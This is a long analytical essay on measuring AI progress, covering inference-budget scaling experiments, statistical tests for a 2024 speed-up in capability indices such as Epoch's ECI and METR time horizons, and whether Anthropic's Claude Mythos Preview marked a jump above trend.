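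Measured scores can fall as the budget grows. Benchek and colleagues tried three models with no token limit, and all three did slightly worse than with a limit of 5 million tokens. The researchers think that a visible limit pushes a model to settle on an answer. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) defines an attainable frontier, the best result that any feasible use of a budget could give. Unlike measured scores, this frontier cannot fall as the budget grows if spending the extra money is optional.

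### A record bought with spending

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes a shift in late 2024 and early 2025 from using more computation in training to using more when a model answers. In the best-known early example, o3-preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $27 per task and 87.5% at about $4,500.

Both scores came from the same model, o3, so the extra spending alone explains the rise from 75.7% to 87.5%, or about 5 points per tenfold increase in spending. On a chart of record scores that showed only the 87.5%, those 12 points would look like the result of a better model. The two results also don't show how much of the 75.7% depended on spending, since they don't include a score for o3 at $1 or for its predecessors at $27.

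Spending can rise even when a model has not bought its record with extra computation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why spending rises: models take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and models spend more on computation relative to the cost of having a person do the same task. The puzzles in o3's two runs were equally hard for people, so larger tasks do not explain its extra spending.

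### Six models with millions of tokens

McFadyen and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran the most systematic comparison of model generations. They tested three successive Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4 in 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 over the same period. All six ran on five benchmarks with the same agent software and prompts, at high reasoning effort. Token caps ranged from 5 to 30 million per run.

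Models rarely use that many tokens unless the software helps them to. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs the software marked each answer right or wrong, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

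The researchers compared the scores at the caps with the scores at the largest budgets that testers typically use:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Software tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
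| SWE-Bench Pro | Software tasks | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their typical budgets are already large. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

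The FrontierMath result is the least certain. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the benchmark's 338 problems, and McFadyen and colleagues used those 12. A gain of 11.7 points therefore equals about one and a half problems. The gains also varied widely among the models.

In these curves, a model gets full credit if any of its answers was correct, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The curves therefore show the performance available to a user who recognises a correct answer when it appears.

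### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues then asked what newer models did better. They measured reach, the share of tasks a model solved in at least two separate runs. For tasks within a model's reach, they also measured reliability (the share of runs that succeeded) and efficiency (the number of output tokens a solution took). For this analysis, they added 71 cybersecurity tasks that AISI had already given to ten models.

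Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. They used significantly fewer tokens on every benchmark except FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, where there was no clear change. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks, reach and reliability improved most on the hardest tasks.

Newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, and this could hide a gain in efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis on only the tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern did not change.

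This is a problem for the idea that the frontier only slides towards lower cost. If it did, each new budget curve would be a copy of the old one, moved to the left:

s_new(x) = s_old(k × x)

A new model with k = 3 would match any score of the old one for a third of the money, and k alone would describe all the progress. But k is not enough when the new model has greater reach, because its curve rises to scores that the old model never attains.

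A plateau in the old model's scores distorts cost ratios just below that plateau. In a hypothetical example, the old model reaches 60% for $10 but needs $1,000 to reach 61%, while the new model needs $5 and $5.50. The new model costs half as much at 60% but about 1/180 as much at 61%. An analyst looking for a jump in efficiency should therefore also compare costs at scores well below the old model's plateau.

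Greater reliability is consistent with falling costs, at least when checking answers is free. If a model's success rate rises from 20% to 80% and the cost per attempt stays the same, its cost-of-pass falls to a quarter of its previous value.

McFadyen and colleagues found no clear gain in efficiency on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 could match o4-mini's score on it with about 5 million tokens instead of 43 million. Much of the difference is probably because o4-mini ran at high effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort. McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort, so a newer model could not save tokens by thinking less. Epoch AI's figures measure token use at a fixed score, so they don't show how much more GPT-5.2 could solve with 43 million tokens.

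### How the budget changes the trend

The choice of budget also affects how fast AI seems to improve. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

That sevenfold increase equals 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower cap, that horizons on these tasks double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the change of cap alone looks like 13 months of progress. An analyst who mixed results from the two caps could easily mistake the effect of the higher cap for a jump.

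Keeping the cap at 2.5 million tokens would avoid this error but could hide a real jump. AISI found that agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, where a better model is most likely to stand out. Among models released in the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher cap. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

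Evidence from public benchmarks is less clear on whether newer models gain more from extra tokens. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped published results by release date and plotted scores against tokens. Newer models scored higher at the same number of tokens and could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off, but the slopes of the curves showed no consistent trend over time.

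The evidence from AISI is stronger for its own tasks because AISI gave the models the same budgets. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best models at each level of token use, so different points on a curve can come from different models. The two also used different benchmarks, and many in the public data are question sets that give an agent little to try out and check.

### The expenditure horizon

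METR (2026) proposed a measure that compares an agent's budget curve with a person's. The expenditure horizon is the highest level of spending at which the agent still does at least as well as a human with the same budget:

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which agent's score with x ≥ human's score with x

On many tasks today, agents improve quickly as the budget grows and then level off, while people continue to improve. The curves therefore cross, and at budgets above that point a human is more cost-effective.

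METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. From both sources, it estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

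Six AI models then tried to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. Each had one run, with up to $10,000 for tokens and computing time. METR retested their solutions many times, because training times vary by chance. In the retests, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left them with horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, which means that with $3,300 it achieved the same speedup as a person would with that amount, about 1.3% at a rate of $2,500 per 1%.

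The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the human cost raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and changes which model ranks first. The $14,400 figure is an extrapolation because it exceeds the $10,000 limit on a run. The human cost is uncertain because it leaves out most of the earlier research that contestants drew on.

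This sensitivity makes the expenditure horizon a poor tool for finding jumps at present. A small change in an agent's curve can move the crossing a long way, especially if the two curves have similar slopes. The weakest models also have a horizon of $0, which cannot be plotted on the log scale that analysts use for trends. Comparing the agents directly avoids the need for a human estimate. By the end of their runs, Opus 4.8 had found a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 one of about 1%.

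The horizon may soon become impossible to measure on some tasks, because the curves never cross if an agent beats people at every budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which are all newer than the six models it did test.

### Few models and particular setups

Running models at many budgets is expensive, so these experiments cover few models. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues includes only three models from each developer. That is enough to compare generations, but too few to estimate how much models usually scatter around a trend, and a test for jumps requires that estimate.

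Every budget curve also measures a model together with its agent software. METR's agents had constant access to 32 chips, and running experiments on those chips made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects that better agent software would make the same speedups cheaper but would probably not raise the largest speedup the agents found.

Benchek and colleagues compared two setups on eight models and found an average difference of 1.2 points, far less than the gap between setups on ARC-AGI-3. But Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, enough to overtake a competitor.

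Splitting a model's token budget across several runs can also change its score. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the tokens of one long run among ten short runs and counting a success in any of them. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, and the success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%. Scores on the other three benchmarks rose by 3 to 6 points. Newer models generally benefited less, so the choice between one long run and many short ones can change the measured gap between generations.

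Converting tokens to dollars adds another assumption. Benchek and colleagues set their dollar caps by assuming that 90% of tokens are input and 10% are output, priced at each provider's highest listed rates. A model that reuses a lot of cached input would cost less than this estimate.

### Tasks that no earlier model could do

If no earlier model can do a task at any price, the cost ratio is undefined because there is no old cost to divide by. Such tasks are common on hard benchmarks. In the accounting study, 93 of the 160 tasks were not fully solved by any model in any run.

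A model may fail a test only because its token budget was too small. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, a tester would have wrongly concluded that all of them lacked the ability.

Repeated failures set a minimum for the old model's cost-of-pass. If a model fails n independent attempts, its true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. Five failures at $10 each are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%, and so with a cost-of-pass as low as $22. If a new model's cost-of-pass is $10, we can conclude only that it is at least 2.2 times cheaper. A hundred failures would raise that minimum to 34 times. Both figures apply only to attempts with a $10 budget, since the old model might succeed with a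 larger one.

METR suggests human cost as another reference point. If an expert would charge $3,000 for a task (20 hours at $150 an hour) and the first model to do it does so for $300, the model costs a tenth as much as the expert. That ratio shows how useful the model is, but not whether it is ahead of the trend in AI costs, because no earlier model has a price for that task.

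## The 2024 speed-up in capability indices

Capability indices are better suited than matched-budget experiments to showing whether the trend itself has changed, because they cover hundreds of models over several years rather than only a few models. Epoch AI has studied this question three times, mainly with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and concluded each time that progress sped up in 2024. The three analyses differ on when the faster trend began and on its shape.

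### A bend in April 2024

The first analysis, summarised in Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI kept the 17 models that set a record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date. It tried 5,000 dates and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

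Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, using an earlier version of the index. Their slope ratio was 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 they used in their simulations, so it did not count as a detection. The two results are not independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores and share many models.

When Epoch AI resampled its data, the middle 90% of slope ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the middle 90% of break dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Even this 17-month range ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024.

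The evidence from before the break is limited because only five of the 17 records date from before 2024, and the gains between them were very uneven. The best score rose from 104 to 119 between December 2021 and March 2022, reached 126 with GPT-4 a year later, and then gained less than a point until February 2024. Scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain, though Epoch AI found that leaving them out did not substantially change its conclusions.

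### What an information criterion penalises

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. An information criterion adds a penalty for each parameter, so the extra ones have to earn their place. Epoch AI used two, the Akaike (AIC) and the Bayesian (BIC). For least-squares fits, apart from a constant, they are

AIC = n × ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

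where n is the number of records, S the squared error and k the number of parameters. Lower is better. A straight line has two parameters, a height and a slope. The bent line has four: a height, two slopes and a break date. With 17 records, the two extra parameters cost 4 points on AIC and 5.7 on BIC, so the bend has to cut the squared error by 21% to win on AIC and by 28% to win on BIC. Epoch AI's results imply a cut of about 42%:

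| Fit to the ECI records | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines that meet | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI used the difference in BIC to estimate that the data are 5.7 times as probable under a trend with a bend as under a straight one. A sceptic who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line would shift to favouring a bend, but only by 1.4 to 1, or a probability of 59%.

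Both criteria are also lenient towards a break date found by search, because they count it as just one ordinary parameter.

A trend with a bend scored better than a straight one on AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets and on BIC in about 80%. These percentages show how much the result depends on particular AI models, but not how often a straight trend would look bent by chance, because Epoch AI drew the resamples from the real data, bend included. Each resample of 17 records, drawn with replacement, also contains only about 11 different records on average. Fewer distinct records are easier to fit with four parameters, yet the penalty still assumes 17. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require artificial series with no bend, like those O'Reilly and Whelan used.

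### The same test on time horizons

A forum analysis, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, used BIC to compare one-line and two-line fits to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, again including only record-setting models. The two-line fit had the better BIC. The analysis then refitted both versions a few thousand times, each time with a random fifth of the points removed, and concluded that two lines clearly fit better.

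One commenter with long experience of such regressions predicted that the break date would vary by several months. Half of the refits with points removed put the date between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty put it at the start of 2023 or earlier. Removing points is a good check on whether the result depends on a few models, but it adds little independent evidence, even when repeated many times, because each reduced dataset keeps four-fifths of the original.

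The size of the speed-up also depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 and doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. The doubling times changed as follows:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

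METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old horizons in both columns. Recent progress is faster than the long-run average with either set of tasks. But the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper without any change in the models. METR suggested in its original study that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that this suggestion rested on only six models.

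### Comparing eight growth curves

A curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted three curve shapes and compared their squared error on the same data. An S-shaped curve had by far the lowest error and predicted that capabilities would soon level off. But the ECI record then rose another six points between February and June 2026. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a straight-line trend and a quadratic trend fit about equally well, but the straight line reaches a one-month time horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027.

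Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged curves by their predictions for models they had not yet seen. It compared eight, where y is the score and t the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | a separate line for each type of model | a possible step and a new rate |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break | BIC decides whether to include the break |
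| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | a slowly rising rate |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | a steadily rising rate |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | a rising rate, with flexible curvature |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | a rate that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite capability at date t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from version 2 of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

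The method is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, the analyst first fits each curve to models released up to June 2024 and uses it to predict the scores of later ones. The window then grows by one observation, and the analyst fits and predicts again, until the data run out. The error at each step is

√( average of (predicted score − actual score)² )

Epoch AI computed this error over several periods but chose in advance to rank the curves by the average error over six months. A longer period would be a harder test of forecasting but leave fewer windows. Fitting the noise in old scores does not lower an overly flexible curve's error, because the noise in later scores is different.

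The results could also depend on how often developers release models. If a company splits one advance into five small releases, a method that treats every release equally gives that advance five times the weight. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. The first used only record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth drew straight lines between records to get a value for every day. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

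Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve still ranked first when some of the data were left out. It ranked the curves again after removing one observation at a time, or one 10% block at a time for the daily data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. In a series of 20 or fewer models, a curve needs to beat the winner in only one trial, so it is easy to qualify. Epoch AI describes the check as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

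### Three measures sped up and one did not

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

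The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. No reasoning model was on sale in June 2024, so no forecaster then could have drawn the second line. The test shows only that the split is a good description once a few reasoning models exist.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI's main explanation is that the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) on working under such limits. The other possibility is that a real break occurred but is hard to detect, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

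Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. This does not explain why WeirdML is the exception, because it is also a programming benchmark with automatic scoring.

### How much depends on GPT-4

The latest of the three analyses uses ECI data from 1 September 2026. Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models rises by 6.

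On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals almost nine months of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI's lines therefore show both a level shift and a slope change.

The slope change is much less certain than the level shift. The older line begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, almost a year before the next record, so this one model strongly affects it. Without GPT-4, the line through the other nine models rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and the slope ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3. The level shift barely changes, at 4.9 points.

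The frontier barely moved for a year after GPT-4's release, so there is no reason to discard GPT-4. The same pause appears on METR's new tasks, where the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 had horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. But the measured speed-up depends heavily on whether the "before" period includes that slow year. Korenblit fitted a line with a bend to METR's data and found that the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14, more than sevenfold, which suggests a nearly flat start. The bent line fitted only slightly better than a straight one, though, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

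### Why the dates disagree

| Analysis | Measure | Form of the change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Capability index | Two lines that meet | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, first analysis | ECI | Two lines that meet | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, first analysis | Time horizon | A 40% faster trend | October 2024 |
| Forum analysis | Time horizon | Piecewise line | Late April 2024 (median) |
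| Korenblit | Time horizon | A bend | Early 2024 |
| Epoch AI, latest analysis | ECI | Separate lines, with a step | September 2024 (first reasoning models) |

Part of the disagreement comes from the shape of the fitted trend. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden step, so the fitted bend comes before the step. If we extend the reasoning line in Epoch AI's latest analysis backwards, it crosses the older line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A change that began in September could therefore look like a bend in the spring.

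But progress may have sped up before September. The older kind of model gained about 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, much more than in the year before. The forum analyst noticed that several models without built-in reasoning were already on METR's faster trend. A commenter suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 and unusually good at programming, might already have benefited from reinforcement learning.

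These explanations are hard to tell apart using the ECI data. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its two lines overlap for less than six months, and dividing models by type is almost the same as dividing them by date. Reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all spread within a few months of each other. A combined record also mixes developers whose progress may have sped up at different times.

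A test for jumps does not need the exact date of the speed-up if it uses only the recent trend as its baseline. For a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's reasoning line predicts an ECI of 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0. The model would have to be more than five months ahead of the line to score above the interval.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computation. The ECI data to 1 September do not show a clear slowdown. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, slightly above the trend line, but no model beat it in July or August. By late August the record was 2.5 points below the trend line, or about two months of progress.

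### Whether the benchmarks changed instead

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the benchmarks may have produced some or all of the speed-up. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes on the ECI scale are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so they separate models more sharply.

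Steeper benchmarks alone should not distort the index, because the ECI estimates a slope for each one. The argument therefore depends on one of two further assumptions: either the new benchmarks changed what the index measures, by giving more weight to skills at which reasoning models excel, or benchmark curves differ in shape as well as in slope and difficulty. The ECI assumes a single shape, and if that is wrong, equal distances on its scale may not represent equal gains in ability.

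Time horizons could have a similar problem. METR's shortest tasks are mostly single actions from one task set, while most of the longer ones come from another set and involve many steps. Suppose a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%. On a task with ten independent steps, it would rise from 35% to 60%. On the logit scale, that gain is about 1.4 times as large as the gain on the single step. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up once models had mastered the short tasks. Progress in METR's raw scores does speed up at about that point, after models can complete roughly 25% of the tasks.

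If this is right, the agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same distortion could affect both. The straight trend on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a relatively low slope, fits this argument and Epoch AI's explanations equally well, and the essay calls the evidence far from conclusive. Refitting the ECI with only benchmarks from before 2024 would be one check, although recent models score near the ceiling on many of them.

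The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in the difficulty of METR's tasks probably explains little of the bend. The record horizon did cross most of that stretch between November 2023 and December 2024, rising from about 9 minutes to 39, but Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates closely match METR's published horizons.

### More capability, at unknown cost

None of these trends shows whether AI became more efficient, because neither the ECI nor METR's horizons account for cost. This matters especially for 2024, when new reasoning models began to cost more per answer. In Epoch AI's first analysis, the scores for o1, o3 and GPT-5 came from high reasoning settings, which earlier record holders such as GPT-4o did not have. Suppose, as an invented figure, that spending ten times as much per answer adds five points to a model's ECI. Spending about nine times as much could then produce the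 whole 4.7-point step of September 2024, with no improvement at a fixed cost.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for GPQA Diamond suggest that larger budgets can affect the slope as well as the step. WeirdML, the only measure without a speed-up, allows models five attempts and no tools. Those restrictions may explain the difference, but limiting attempts is not the same as limiting tokens or dollars.

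Finding out whether the efficiency frontier also sped up in 2024 would require budget curves for models from before and after the change, but the largest such experiment, by McFadyen and colleagues, only covers models from 2025 onward.

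## Claude Mythos Preview: a one-time step or a faster trend

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected partners could use it, mostly to secure important programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that the company's capability trend had bent upwards. The bend could be a one-time step or the start of a faster trend.

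### A slope that rests on one model

Anthropic measured the trend on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

Anthropic kept only the models that set a company record, each at its best-scoring setting, and fitted one straight line before a break date and another after it. It tried three break dates, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

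The ratios differ so much because very few models came after either break. Only Mythos Preview came after Opus 4.6, by 61 days. With a single later model, the slope ratio depends entirely on that model's lead over the old line:

slope ratio = 1 + lead / (old slope × years since the break)

Anthropic published the lead later that month, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it. That is five months of progress. The formula then gives a ratio of 1 + 5.8/(13.6 × 0.167) = 3.6. The result changes a great deal if Mythos Preview's true score is two points lower or higher:

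| Break set at | Lead of 3.8 points | Lead of 5.8 points | Lead of 7.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The second row assumes that Opus 4.6 was exactly on the old line, which makes the later line less steep. Moving the break by ten weeks changes the ratio about as much as changing the score by four points.

The later slope also depends on the date used for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Counting from that date would make the slope about three times steeper again, although staff had probably also used Opus 4.6 before its release.

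### Is the lead larger than chance?

The lead of 5.8 points is a better basis for a test than the ratio, because it does not depend on a break date. Whether the lead is larger than chance would explain depends on how much the eight earlier models scatter around their line. Suppose they are evenly spaced over two years, and Mythos Preview's score is about as uncertain as GPT-5.4 Pro's on the public index, with a 90% interval about five points wide. If the scatter is 1 point, a new model has to be 4.9 points above the line to count as a jump at the 95% level, and Mythos Preview does count. If the scatter is 1.5 points, the threshold rises to 5.9 points, and Mythos Preview falls just short.

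Anthropic describes the historical trend as steady, which favours the smaller figure. But it also says the error bars on Mythos Preview are quite large, because most of its benchmarks are too easy to measure the model's ability precisely.

Those error bars are probably too narrow as well. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would if each sample used entirely new benchmarks. For a simple average, they vary only half as much. If the same holds for the AECI, the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks is about twice what the error bars show. Anthropic calls this choice its greatest source of uncertainty.

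Anthropic also repeated the analysis for each past release date, using only the data available at the time. This check is useful because any new record can look like a break when it first appears. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and the method.

### The next model was back on the old line

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the old trend line, a gap that equals less than one month of progress and is within the normal scatter.

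Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not set a record. A fit that uses only records can leave out evidence that most of a company's models are still on trend.

Mythos Preview belongs to a new family of models, above Opus. If a new training technique had produced its whole lead, Anthropic could have used the technique for Opus 4.7 too, and Opus 4.7 would probably be well above the trend line. Opus 4.7 is not, which fits better with a lead that came largely from making a bigger model. This evidence is not decisive, since Anthropic may have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before the technique was ready.

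Opus 4.7 also provides almost no evidence on whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research. Even counting from February, staff had used Mythos Preview for less than two months before Opus 4.7 came out.

### Other measures of the same model

Other measures of Mythos Preview disagree on whether it was ahead of trend:

| Measure | Result for Mythos Preview | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | 5.8 points above Anthropic's line | About 5 months |
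| Epoch AI's cyber index | Far above the line since early 2025 | About 7 months |
| METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) | Too uncertain to tell |
| Public ECI, by conversion | On trend, according to Ramez Naam | None |

The cyber index comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen security benchmarks in the same way as the ECI. Most of them test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead, by about 3 months, with an interval of 1 to 5. The trend line may be too shallow, since models from two developers are ahead of it and it covers little more than a year.

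Some testers found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that these testers used an early version of the model, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The stronger April version has the seven-month lead, which appears most clearly on newer, harder benchmarks.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker than the evidence on exploiting them. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits, so the rise could reflect more spending rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real.

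A five-month lead also applies only to the skills an index covers. Mythos Preview stood out most in security, so an analyst who chooses to measure security after hearing about the model is likely to find a larger jump than one who chose an area beforehand.

METR's time horizon provides little evidence on whether Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. At METR's recent doubling time of 89 days, a model released 61 days later should reach about 19 hours, and a model five months ahead of that trend should reach about 63 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview includes 19 hours but not 63, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

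The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the AECI scores to the public scale and concluded that Mythos Preview was on trend there. A linear conversion would change the lead and the slope by the same factor, so Mythos Preview would still be five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier models. Naam's result must therefore come from a nonlinear conversion, an error in the converted scores or a comparison with all developers instead of Anthropic alone. The last explanation is plausible because Anthropic's next record-setter on the public index, Claude Fable 5, was only slightly above the trend line for the whole industry.

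### Past the frontier or along it

All these measures leave out cost, and Mythos Preview was much more expensive than Anthropic's other models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its price at about five times theirs. A model with record capability has no cost ratio, but we can still ask whether Mythos Preview's extra capability was more than we should expect at five times the price.

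Suppose that capability at a fixed price rises by r points a year and that the price of a fixed capability falls F-fold a year. A buyer who waits a year can take the progress either as r more points or as an F-fold saving. Paying F times as much today should therefore also buy about r points, and paying k times as much should buy

extra points = r × ln(k) / ln(F)

Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points above Opus 4.7, allowing for the nine days between them. With k = 5, the formula gives:

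| Progress at a fixed price | Prices fall 5-fold a year | Prices fall 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year | 13.6 points expected | 9.5 points expected |
| 6.8 points a year | 6.8 points expected | 4.8 points expected |

The first row shows the expected gain if all of Anthropic's past progress came at a fixed price. The second shows it if half of that progress came from higher spending, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond. In every case, the expected gain is larger than 4.5 points. On listed prices, Mythos Preview therefore looks like model C in the first example, a better but more expensive model further along the existing frontier.

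This conclusion depends on how many tokens the model needs. If Mythos Preview used half as many tokens per task as Opus 4.7, it would cost 2.5 times as much per task. The expected gain in the second row would then fall to between 2.7 and 3.9 points, and Mythos Preview would be past the frontier. Its listed price may also be a poor guide to its running cost, since Anthropic was selling it to a few partners with little direct competition.

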